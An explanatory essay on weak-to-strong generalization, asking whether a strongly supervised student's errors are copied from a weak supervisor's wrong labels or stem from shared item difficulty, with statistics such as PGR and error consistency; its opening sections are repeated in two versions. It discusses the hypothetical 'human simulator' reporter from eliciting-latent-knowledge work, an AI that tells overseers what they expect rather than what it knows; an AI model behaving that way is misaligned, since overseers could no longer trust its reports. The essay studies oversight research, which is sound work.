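# Copied label errors and shared difficulty as explanations of a weakly supervised student's mistakes

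## What are the two explanations, and what does each predict?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable pretrained model, trained on a less capable model's answers, to become more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper, and described the experiment that later work mostly follows. They were concerned that people may one day have to train models whose work they cannot reliably check. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so a small language model, called the weak supervisor, stands in for the human judge, and its answers are used to train a large model, called the strong student.

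The student usually beats its supervisor, but it does worse than when it is trained on correct answers. Its remaining mistakes tend to be on items the supervisor also got wrong. This overlap has two possible explanations: the student learned the supervisor's mistakes, or the items were hard and the student would have missed them anyway.

### The experiment

For language tasks, Burns and colleagues took 22 public datasets (on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and so on), turned each into yes-or-no questions and balanced the classes, so that guessing scores 50%.

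1. Split the training data in half, keeping related items, such as two questions about one passage, in the same half.
2. Train the small model on the first half with correct labels. This gives the weak supervisor.
3. Let the supervisor predict the answers for the second half. These predictions, right or wrong, are the weak labels. In the language tasks they are probabilities, so they carry some information about where the supervisor was unsure.
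4. Fine-tune the large model on the weak labels. This gives the strong student.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task.
6. Test all three on held-out items.

The split in the first step keeps the supervisor from labelling items it was trained on, since those labels would overstate its accuracy on new items. The student never trains on a weak label for any test item.

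The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 90%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 30 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. In 2023, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

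Both the design and the measure are still in use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 4-billion-parameter student on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents, which could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, reached 0.97. But one of the agents' best ideas gave a gain within the noise when tried on a production-scale model, so it would be rash to treat the gap as closed.

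Some reported figures resemble PGR but use a different baseline. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a "recovery" measured from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR is measured from the supervisor's accuracy. In one of the paper's settings, the supervisor scores 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8%, the student trained on randomly chosen weak labels 74.7%, and the same student trained on correct labels 81.2%. The paper's recovery is 12%, but PGR is 83% because it attributes to the weak labels accuracy that the student had before training.

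Neither measure identifies which items the student gets wrong. In the toy example, the supervisor misses 400 of the 1,000 test items, the student misses 280 and the ceiling misses 100. PGR is 0.4 whether the student learned its 280 errors from the supervisor or would have made them anyway.

### One counterfactual question

When the supervisor and the student both get a test item wrong, the question is whether the student would still have got it wrong if the weak labels had been correct. Everything else stays fixed, including the pretrained model, the training items and the number of training steps.

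If the student would still have erred after training on correct labels, the mistake is due to shared difficulty. The item is hard for both models, and the labels made no difference. If the student would have answered correctly, the labels caused the mistake. In the standard case, the student copied an error it learned from wrong labels.

The strong ceiling is the closest practical approximation to this counterfactual. If all 100 of the ceiling's errors in the toy example were also among the student's 280, then 100 of the student's errors would count as difficulty and 180 would come from the labels. But the overlap may not be complete. A student can correctly answer some items that the ceiling misses, and two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline items, so the subtraction gives only an estimate and can't determine the cause of each error. "Difficulty" also depends on the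 student and training recipe, and it includes items that are hard for reasons such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

In a simple mathematical setting the split is exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that can represent only some of the functions that might relate inputs to answers. Write f for the true function and f + e for the supervisor's, so that e is the supervisor's error. Let P keep the part of a function that the student can represent, and let Q keep the remainder. A student that fits the weak labels as well as it can learns Pf + Pe, and its mean squared error is

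‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

Here ‖Qf‖² measures difficulty, the error that would remain if the labels were perfect, and ‖Pe‖² is the part of the supervisor's error that passes into the student. The rest of the supervisor's error, Qe, drops out because the student cannot express it. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how much of its error a student will copy.

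I would not lean on the formula beyond its setting.

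## What are the two explanations, and what does each predict?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable pretrained model to become more accurate than the less capable model whose answers it was trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) named the effect and set out the experiment that later work mostly follows. The motive was that human judges may one day have to train models whose work they cannot reliably check. Nobody can test that situation directly yet, so the experiment uses a small language model (the weak supervisor) in place of the human judge and a large one (the strong student) as the model being trained.

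The student usually outperforms its supervisor but does worse than it does when trained on correct answers, and its mistakes tend to be on items the supervisor also got wrong. This overlap has two simple explanations. The student may have learned the supervisor's mistakes, or the items may be hard enough that the student would have missed them anyway.

### The experiment

For language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets, on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They balanced each dataset to have equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing scores 50%.

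1. Split the training data in half, keeping related items, such as two questions about one passage, in the same half.
2. Train the small model on the first half with correct labels. This gives the weak supervisor.
3. Let the supervisor predict the answers for the second half. These predictions, right or wrong, are the weak labels. In the language tasks they are probabilities, so they carry some information about where the supervisor was unsure.
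4. Fine-tune the large model on the weak labels. This gives the strong student.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task.
6. Test all three on held-out items.

The split keeps the supervisor from labelling items whose answers it has already seen, which would inflate the accuracy of its labels. The student never trains on a weak label for any test item, so it cannot have memorised the supervisor's answers to the test items.

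The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 90%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. In 2023, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

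Researchers still use both the design and the measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 4-billion-parameter student on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents, which could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, reached 0.97. But when one of the agents' best ideas was tried on a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise, so it is too early to treat the gap as closed.

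*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a "recovery" that resembles PGR but starts from the strong model's score before any training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's score. The two measures can differ greatly. In one of the paper's settings, the supervisor scores 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8%, the student after training on randomly chosen weak labels 74.7%, and the same student trained on correct labels 81.2%. The paper's recovery is 12%, but PGR computed from the same scores is 83%, because PGR counts the untrained student's lead over the supervisor as a gain from the weak labels.

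Neither measure shows which items the student gets wrong. In the toy example, on 1,000 test items, the supervisor misses 400, the student 280 and the ceiling 100. PGR is 0.4 whether the student's 280 errors are copied from the supervisor's labels or fall on items the student would have gotten wrong anyway.

### One counterfactual question

When the supervisor and the student both get a test item wrong, we can ask whether the student would still have gotten it wrong if the weak labels had been correct, with the same pretrained model, training items and number of steps.

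If the student would still have made the mistake after training on correct labels, the explanation is shared difficulty. The item is hard for both models, and the wrong labels made no difference. If the student would have answered correctly, the wrong labels caused the mistake. In the standard case, the student copied the error, meaning it learned to make the mistake by training on wrong labels.

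The strong ceiling is the closest practical approximation to this counterfactual. If all 100 of the ceiling's errors in the toy example were also among the student's 280, then 100 would count as difficulty and 180 would trace back to the labels. But the overlap may not be complete, because a student can correctly answer some items that the ceiling misses, and two training runs of one model will differ on borderline items. The subtraction therefore estimates how many errors each explanation accounts for, but can't determine the cause of each error. "Difficulty" also depends on the particular student and training recipe, and it includes items that are hard for uninteresting reasons, such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

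In a simple mathematical setting the split is exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that can represent only some of the functions that might relate inputs to answers. Write f for the true function and f + e for the supervisor's, so that e is the supervisor's error. Let P keep the part of a function that the student can represent, and let Q keep the remainder. A student that fits the weak labels as well as it can learns Pf + Pe, and its mean squared error is

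‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

Here ‖Qf‖² is difficulty, the error that would remain under perfect labels, and ‖Pe‖² is the part of the supervisor's error that passes into the student. The rest of the supervisor's error, Qe, does not affect the student's error because the student cannot express it. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how much of its error a student will copy.

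The formula does not generalize far beyond its setting. For other linear learners, it includes a cross term, and wrong labels can then partly cancel the student's own bias. Fine-tuning a language model is not linear.

### Two ways to copy

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and it marks nearly every review containing "not" as unfavourable. It mislabels "not bad at all", for example. A student trained on its labels could go wrong in two different ways.

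The student could memorise that this particular review has the label "unfavourable" and repeat the label when the same review comes up again. That produces errors on training items but need not reduce accuracy elsewhere. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models quickly reach 100% accuracy on arithmetic training sets containing wrong labels, and their accuracy on test items improves markedly only later. Larger models memorise sooner. These small arithmetic problems are very different from fine-tuning a pretrained language model, but they show that a model can fit its wrong labels and still generalise.

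Or the student could learn the pattern behind the wrong labels, here "not means unfavourable", and apply it to reviews it has never seen. Only this form of copying can produce systematic errors on held-out items, which are the errors PGR counts. It also doesn't require the student to see any example more than once. In the reward-modelling runs of Burns and colleagues, which passed over the data once, students far larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then lost test accuracy well before the pass was complete. Since no training example had been repeated, whatever they learned from the labels was general.

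*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raised a broader form of this worry before the experiment. It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, and a component, the reporter, that learns to answer people's questions about what happened there. People supply the training answers. The reporter might become a "direct translator", which puts what the system has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer that a person watching the camera footage would give. If the people ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, since it "correctly copies the mistake". If they make none, the two reporters fit the training data equally well, and this second case is the paper's main concern.

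A weakly supervised student that has learned its supervisor's error pattern is a milder version of the human simulator. Burns and colleagues point out that their setup may understate the danger of such imitation. Their students trained on text that reflects human thinking, not on the outputs of small language models, so imitating a weak model may be harder for them than imitating people would be for a future system.

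### Missing examples

The counterfactual question, as stated so far, misclassifies a mixed case. Suppose the supervisor's labels on ironic reviews are close to random. The student then has no pattern to copy, but it also has no usable examples of irony, so it may fail on ironic test items that correct labels would have taught it to handle. Correcting the labels would remove this error, as it would a copied one, but deleting the wrong labels would not.

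Burns and colleagues found evidence that this kind of shortage matters. They rated each item's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, then trained models on equal numbers of items below various difficulty cutoffs, with every label correct. Accuracy generally rose as the training set included harder items. In chess, models trained only on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than the same models without that training, and sometimes did slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language items often still did well, so a capable student can make up for part of the shortage.

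Theorists make a similar distinction. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that weak labels can hurt by passing on errors or by omitting aspects of the task that the supervisor cannot represent. These are harder to separate in regression models. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that a supervisor's blind spots limit the student, because the student discards information it could have learned in order to match the labels. If the supervisor is blind to a feature, its labels don't depend on that feature, and a student that fits them learns that the feature makes no difference. The supervisor's omission thus becomes an error in the student, and the term ‖Pe‖² counts it as transmitted error.

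### Why the errors land in the same places

Copied errors occur where the supervisor fails, because that is where the student gets wrong labels and can learn the pattern behind them. Missing examples also produce errors there, since the student lacks correct labels for those items. Under shared difficulty, whatever made an item hard for the supervisor, such as rare knowledge or misleading wording, often makes it hard for the student too. Shared difficulty is especially plausible in the 2023 experiments, where supervisor and student had the same general architecture and pretraining dataset and differed mainly in scale. High agreement between the two, which Burns and colleagues read as a sign of imitation, is therefore roughly what we should expect in advance.

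Neither explanation requires the student to model or exploit its supervisor. A student can learn the false rule that "not" means a review is unfavourable without representing who wrote the labels or what would please them. Ordinary training is enough to produce copying, because it adjusts the student until its outputs fit the labels, including the wrong ones. Shared difficulty doesn't even require the student to learn from the wrong labels.

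The two explanations make different predictions when something in the experiment changes. In the table, "copying" means learning the pattern in the label errors, because memorised labels do not affect the student's answers on the test items.

| Change to the experiment | Copying | Missing examples | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the weak labels | Errors disappear | Errors disappear | Errors remain |
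| Delete the wrong labels without replacing them | Errors mostly disappear | Errors remain | Errors remain |
| Use a supervisor that is equally accurate but wrong on other items | Errors move to the new supervisor's mistakes | Errors move to the new gaps | Errors stay on the same items |
| Train for longer on the same weak labels | Errors increase | Little change | Little change |
| Use a more capable student | Unclear | Errors decrease if the student can extrapolate from easy items | Errors decrease, and so do the ceiling's |

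These are tendencies, and real experiments will mix them. The bottom row is the least helpful for copying because a larger student can better fit a complicated pattern of errors but also starts with more knowledge that conflicts with the wrong labels. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors. Shared difficulty directly predicts this result, while copying is only compatible with it.

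Prolonged training is, in principle, more informative. With unlimited data, a student that only fits the weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that theories of why students stop short of this usually assume that the student has greater capacity than the supervisor, that it has heavier or different regularization, or that training stops before it has absorbed all of the errors.

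### What depends on the answer

If a student's remaining errors are mostly copied, the remedy is a better training signal: a better supervisor, a filter that discards doubtful labels, or a loss that lets the student disagree with the supervisor's labels. If the items are too hard for the student, only a more capable model will help. If the errors come from missing examples, the student needs correct labels on hard items, which are the labels a weak supervisor is least able to provide.

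In the setting from Uzunoğlu and colleagues where the untrained student scored 73.8%, training on randomly chosen weak labels left the student wrong on 25.3% of test items. Training on correct labels left it wrong on 18.8%, so label errors accounted for about a quarter of its mistakes. Keeping only the weak labels that a trained filter judged reliable lowered the error rate to 19.1%, almost as low as with correct labels. This gives the copying explanation some support but doesn't prove it, because the filter also changed which items the student trained on, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit part of the benefit to a selection that favours easy items.

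## Does agreement with the supervisor's wrong labels show copying?

On yes-or-no tasks, how often a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes cannot by itself show copying, although it looks like the most direct evidence. Each item has only one wrong answer, so a student that errs on an item the supervisor got wrong must give the supervisor's answer, whatever caused the error. Burns and colleagues measured this agreement and concluded that their students were imitating, but the agreement figures alone do not support that conclusion on these tasks.

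### Three agreement figures

Overall agreement is the share of test items on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. It combines success (agreeing with a right answer) and failure (agreeing with a wrong one), so it helps to split it. Write p for the supervisor's accuracy, R for agreement on the items the supervisor gets right, and W for agreement on the items it gets wrong. Then

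overall agreement = pR + (1 − p)W

In the toy example, the supervisor misses 400 of 1,000 test items and the student misses 280. Suppose 240 of the student's errors are on items the supervisor also misses, and the other 40 are on the 600 items the supervisor answers correctly. If every item has two possible answers, R is 560 out of 600 (93%), W is 240 out of 400 (60%), and overall agreement is 800 out of 1,000 (80%).

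Computing R and W requires the correct answers. Overall agreement can be computed without them, so it can't show whether a student's departures from its supervisor are improvements. Li and Cai construct a regression example in which the truth changes but the supervisor's and student's predictions, and therefore the amount by which they disagree, stay the same. The student's mean squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's under one version of the truth and 3 lower under the other.

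*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that in regression, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Such guarantees depend heavily on their assumptions. In Li and Cai's example, the student cannot represent one component of the truth, and in one of the two cases it ends up worse than its supervisor. On yes-or-no items, the student's gain in accuracy cannot exceed its rate of disagreement with the supervisor, and equals that rate only if every disagreement is a correction. The toy student disagrees with its supervisor on 200 items, correcting 160 errors and making 40 new ones, for a net gain of 120 items, or 12 points.

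### When there are only two answers

Take an item whose correct answer is "yes" and which the supervisor answers "no". If the student answers "yes", it is right and it disagrees with the supervisor. If it answers "no", it is wrong and it agrees. There is no third outcome, so over all the items the supervisor gets wrong,

W = the student's error rate on those items

This holds whether the student copied every mistake or none. It also holds for the strong ceiling, which never saw a weak label, and for coin flips, which have a W of about 50%.

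Using probabilities instead of hard answers doesn't help distinguish copying from shared difficulty. With two possible answers, a student that gives the supervisor's wrong answer a probability of 0.8 gives the correct answer 0.2. A measure of how well the student fits the wrong label therefore also measures how badly it fits the right one.

Burns and colleagues also compare overall agreement with accuracy, and the same algebra shows what those comparisons mean. On two-answer tasks,

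overall agreement − student accuracy = (1 − p)(2W − 1)

so agreement exceeds the student's accuracy exactly when the student misses more than half of the items its supervisor missed. Burns and colleagues saw agreement drop below student accuracy in a handful of settings with the auxiliary confidence loss, and they describe such a student as fitting the true concept better than its weak labels. In terms of errors, it means that W was below 50%.

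Their argument about imitation relies on a comparison with the supervisor's accuracy:

overall agreement − p = (1 − p)W − p(1 − R)

The right-hand side is the share of items that both models get wrong minus the share that only the student gets wrong. Agreement above supervisor accuracy therefore means that most of the student's errors fall on items the supervisor also missed. If the supervisor is right more than half the time, this rules out the two models erring independently, because independent errors would put agreement below the supervisor's accuracy.

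Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy does not rule out shared difficulty. Suppose that 80 of the toy ceiling's 100 errors fall among the supervisor's 400. The two then agree on 66% of items, the 580 that both get right and the 80 that both get wrong. That is above the supervisor's accuracy of 60%, so the ceiling would count as imitating the supervisor under this test, even though it never saw a weak label. How much real models' errors overlap without copying is an empirical question.

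### When there are many answers

A shared wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose 30 of the legal moves in a chess position are mistakes. If all 30 were equally likely to be chosen, two models that erred independently would choose the same one about 3% of the time. Repeated agreement on wrong moves would then suggest that one model had learned from the other.

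But wrong moves are not equally tempting. A capture that wins a knight and loses the queen two moves later may attract both models for the same reason. Suppose that each model, when it errs, chooses wrong option i with probability qᵢ, independently of the other model. Their wrong answers then match with probability

q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …

If one of the 30 moves accounts for 80% of the errors and the others share the rest evenly, the two models match 64% of the time without any copying. Multiple-choice exams can have the same problem, because their writers often include plausible wrong options.

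A shared wrong answer is good evidence of copying only if the answer is unusual. The best evidence would be a wrong answer that comes from a quirk of the supervisor and that the same strong model never gives after training on correct labels.

When items have more than two possible answers, W also no longer equals the student's error rate on the items the supervisor got wrong, because the student can give a different wrong answer. Low agreement with the supervisor on those items therefore doesn't show that the student got them right.

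Several of the language datasets in the 2023 experiments began as multiple-choice questions. Burns and colleagues turned each candidate answer into a separate item to be labeled correct or incorrect, and aimed to keep equal numbers of right and wrong candidates for each question. This made the tasks uniform and easy to score, but it removed most of the information about whether the supervisor and the student would have chosen the same wrong option.

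### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues found that students given naive training, which simply fits them to the weak labels, had high agreement with their supervisors on the language tasks, chess and reward modelling, at all model sizes. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. They took this as a sign that the student was imitating some of the supervisor's errors.

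The language tasks and reward modelling both have two possible answers, so everything above about two-answer items applies to them. The high agreement shows that the student's errors overlap with the supervisor's, which both copying and shared difficulty predict.

Chess could have been more informative. The model has to name the best move, and the weak label is the move the supervisor rates most likely. A count of identical wrong moves would have been some evidence of copying, especially if it excluded the obvious blunders. But Burns and colleagues plot only overall agreement for chess, which combines shared right moves with shared wrong ones.

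They had other reasons to suspect imitation, such as the loss of test accuracy during training. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. Difficulty alone cannot explain why a model would fail puzzles it could solve before training, so the training must have done some harm. But that harm may not have come from learning wrong moves, because fine-tuning on easy puzzles with correct labels also sometimes lowered performance on the hardest ones, as described earlier.

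Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors in all three settings. On the language tasks, the decline was especially strong on the items the supervisor got wrong. They called this surprising, since a larger student has more capacity to fit the labels, including the wrong ones.

It is unclear whether all the students in this comparison were trained for the planned number of steps. Burns and colleagues say that these students did not use early stopping, but they write in their appendix that they stopped the language runs early, based on accuracy against held-out weak labels. Early stopping probably doesn't explain the trend, because the chess and reward-modelling runs did not use it and showed the same decline.

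### The dispute over 28 points

An argument on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, shows how easy it is to read too much into these figures. The argument took place in the comments under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about whether training can give AI systems the goals people intend. In the dialogue, the optimist points out that image classifiers can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when noisy labels outnumber correct ones by twenty to one, as long as no single wrong label is as common as the right one. The optimist infers that biased human ratings might do only a little harm.

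Commenters disagreed about how far that result carries over. One objection was that the correct label stays the most common one in such experiments, whereas the worry about human raters is that they predictably favour the wrong answer in some cases. The film-review supervisor described earlier also does this, since it usually mislabels favourable reviews containing "not", and collecting more labels from it will not correct the error.

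Another participant pointed to the weak-to-strong results as evidence for optimism, because larger students kept improving under a fixed supervisor. The commenter who had raised the objection replied with a calculation, using rough readings from the plots of Burns and colleagues:

| Items | Share of all items | Agreement with supervisor | Student errors, in points | Commenter's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
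| Supervisor right | 60% | 90% | 6 | Plain inability |
| Supervisor wrong | 40% | 70% | 28 | Overfitting to weak labels |
| All | 100% | 82% | 34 | |

The commenter chose 70% as a middle value for agreement on supervisor errors, which varies a lot with the student's size. On these figures, the student is wrong on 34% of all items, including 28% where the supervisor was also wrong. The commenter concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

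The arithmetic is correct, but the last column of the table does not follow from it. According to a reply, attributing all 28 points to overfitting assumes that the student would otherwise answer every one of those items correctly, and there is no reason to expect that. The 28 points include both errors learned from the labels and errors due to inability. The reply added that a weak and a strong model would make partly correlated errors even if both trained on correct labels, because some items are harder than others and the models share traits.

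How much this matters depends on the strong ceiling, which the agreement plots leave out. If the ceiling misses 10% of all items, and 8 of those 10 points fall on the supervisor's errors, subtracting those 8 leaves about 20 of the 28 points to attribute to the labels. If the ceiling misses 30% of all items, with 26 points on the supervisor's errors, only about 2 of the 28 points remain, even though the student's agreement figures are the same.

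The reply may have gone too far in arguing that almost none of the student's errors can come from overfitting when the student and the supervisor are about the same size. Its reason was that a student of that size trained on correct labels would be roughly equivalent to the supervisor. The two would have similar accuracy, but they could fail on different items. Training on weak labels could then lead the student to copy some of the supervisor's mistakes without changing its total number of errors.

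### Why do larger students agree less?

Burns and colleagues interpret the decline with size as a finding about imitation. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They compare this with findings from knowledge distillation, in which a student model trains to match a teacher model's outputs, that students often match their teachers poorly even when they have enough capacity to do better. The optimistic participant on LessWrong similarly concluded that a more capable student learns to ignore its supervisor's mistakes.

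The reply to the 28-point calculation suggests a simpler explanation, that the larger student is just better at the task. It misses fewer of the items its supervisor missed, which on two-answer tasks means it agrees with fewer of the supervisor's errors. A perfect student would agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor on exactly 60% of items and on none of its errors. A student no larger than its supervisor has roughly the same abilities, so we should expect it to make many of the same errors. Agreement with the supervisor's errors would therefore fall as students became more capable, even if none of them had copied anything.

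This reading is the safer default because it assumes only that larger models are more capable, which their results with correct labels generally bear out. But it doesn't show that larger students copy less. Agreement on supervisor errors can fall while the harm from wrong labels grows:

| | Student's error rate where supervisor is wrong | Ceiling's error rate on the same items | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
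| Small student (invented figures) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Large student (invented figures) | 50% | 15% | 35 points |

The large student agrees with fewer of the supervisor's errors, but the weak labels lower its accuracy more, because it could have correctly answered most of the items on which it shares those errors.

With a given supervisor, larger chess students agreed with it less, but their PGR also fell. With the smallest supervisors, students' accuracy hardly rose with size, so a drop in agreement there could not mean that larger students were right more often. It would have to include different wrong moves, or new errors on puzzles the supervisor had solved. On the language tasks, PGR rose with student size, which makes it easier to defend the view that lower agreement there means larger students were right more often.

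### Newer models

Few studies appear to measure how often newer models agree with their supervisors' wrong labels. The closest is *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which studies 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language tasks from 2023. The supervisors have 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. The paper measures how similar the two models in each pair are before the student trains on weak labels, then tests whether that similarity predicts how much the student will gain.

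Copying cannot explain the similarity at this point because the student has not yet seen a weak label. The similarity must come from something else, such as the difficulty of the items or similar pretraining data. The paper finds that complementary knowledge, where each model has knowledge the other lacks, is crucial to the gains. This helps explain the paper's starting puzzle of how a student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% with a supervisor that is 70% accurate. However, the students trained with the confidence loss, so the experiment does not repeat the naive runs.

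*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as their capabilities increase. This does not contradict the 2023 trend, which concerned increasingly capable students with a fixed supervisor, but it makes agreement figures from different years hard to compare. If newer supervisors and students already share more mistakes before weak-to-strong training, repeating the 2023 measurements with them could show more overlap at the same accuracy even if the students copied no more than before.

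Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, expect capability to have the opposite effect from the one Burns and colleagues observed. They argue that strong models fit their training data so well that they may overfit to wrong labels. Their remedy improves both the weak labels and the questions in the training set, because discarding wrong labels alone can leave the student with poorer questions and weak performance on hard ones. In tests with three series of language models on two mathematics benchmarks, this remedy raised PGR substantially, to as much as 100% for some models.

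That is good evidence that better training data helps, but PGR can't show whether the students had been copying. A mathematics problem usually has many possible wrong answers, so it would be useful to know how often the student and the strong ceiling each gave the same wrong answer as the supervisor.

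## How much do errors overlap when no model has copied another?

Separately trained models fail on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. It is therefore hard to tell how many of a student's errors were copied from its supervisor without estimating how many the two would share because of difficulty alone.

### What difficulty alone predicts

Let s(x) be the probability that the supervisor gets item x wrong. Let t(x) be the probability that the student gets it wrong after training on labels that owe nothing to the supervisor. These probabilities allow for accidents such as the order of the training examples. Because the two models train separately, an error by one on a given item tells us nothing more about whether the other will err on it. The share of items that both get wrong is then the average of s(x)t(x), which equals

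supervisor's error rate × student's error rate + Cov(s, t)

The product is the overlap we would expect if the two models' errors fell on items at random. The covariance, Cov(s, t), is positive when the items that are harder for one model tend to be harder for the other, and it can be negative when they tend to be easier for the other. It is zero if every item is equally hard for at least one of the models.

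Software engineers worked out a version of this argument in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the finished versions vote, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams do not guarantee this. For each input x, they considered the share θ(x) of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs picked at random then both fail with probability

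(average of θ)² + variance of θ

so failures are independent only if every input is equally likely to defeat a program. A low failure rate is no protection. Suppose that 1% of inputs defeat half of all programs and the rest defeat none. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, but two programs fail together on 0.25%, which is a hundred times the rate that independence predicts.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification and told them not to discuss the work. The program had to decide whether radar signals called for launching an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases. Each program was right on more than 99% of them, yet on some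 cases eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of cases, independent failures would have led eight programs to fail on the same case in only about one such experiment in five thousand. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were inherently harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

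### A worked example

Suppose half the items on a yes-or-no test are easy and half are hard, and two models err independently within each half.

| Items | Supervisor wrong | Student wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard half | 75% | 45% | 33.75% |
| All | 40% | 25% | 17% |

Multiplying the overall error rates predicts that both models are wrong on 10% of items. They are both wrong on 17%, and the extra 7 points are the covariance. The student errs on 42.5% of the items the supervisor got wrong (17 out of 40) but only 13.3% of those it got right (8 out of 60). Neither model has copied anything, yet it looks as if the supervisor's mistakes had tripled the student's error rate. The two models also give the same answer on 69% of items, which is more than the supervisor's accuracy of 60%.

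Copying could produce the same figures. Suppose instead that every item is equally hard and the supervisor errs on a random 40% of them. The student would err on 13.3% of items on its own, but it also copies about 34% of the supervisor's errors. As before, it errs on 42.5% of the items the supervisor got wrong and on 25% of all items. Any statistic computed only from how many items both models got right, both got wrong, or only one got right will be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires information about the items themselves or about the same student trained differently.

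### Correcting for accuracy

A common response to the overlap problem is to subtract the agreement that two models' accuracies would produce by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic called Cohen's kappa for this purpose and named the result error consistency. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. For models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ that err independently, the expected overlap is

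c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 when the models fail together as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. In the worked example, c_obs is 0.69 and c_exp is 0.55, so κ is about 0.31.

That figure is larger than it may look. The student makes fewer errors than the supervisor, so κ can be at most 0.67, which it reaches if the supervisor also gets wrong every example the student does. κ can reach 1 only when the two models have equal accuracy, so comparing it between students of different accuracy is risky.

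Correcting for accuracy does not correct for difficulty. The algebra in Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, makes the reason plain. They compare vision models with people and rewrite the formula as

κ = 2Cov / (1 − c_exp)

where Cov is the covariance between a model's correct answers and the share of people who answered each item correctly. The same identity holds for two models. Subtracting chance agreement removes the product of the error rates but leaves the covariance, which in the null model is the entire effect of difficulty. Athreya and Malladi accordingly call κ a "difficulty-alignment" measure. In the worked example, κ is 0 among the easy items and 0 among the hard ones, and it is positive only when we pool them.

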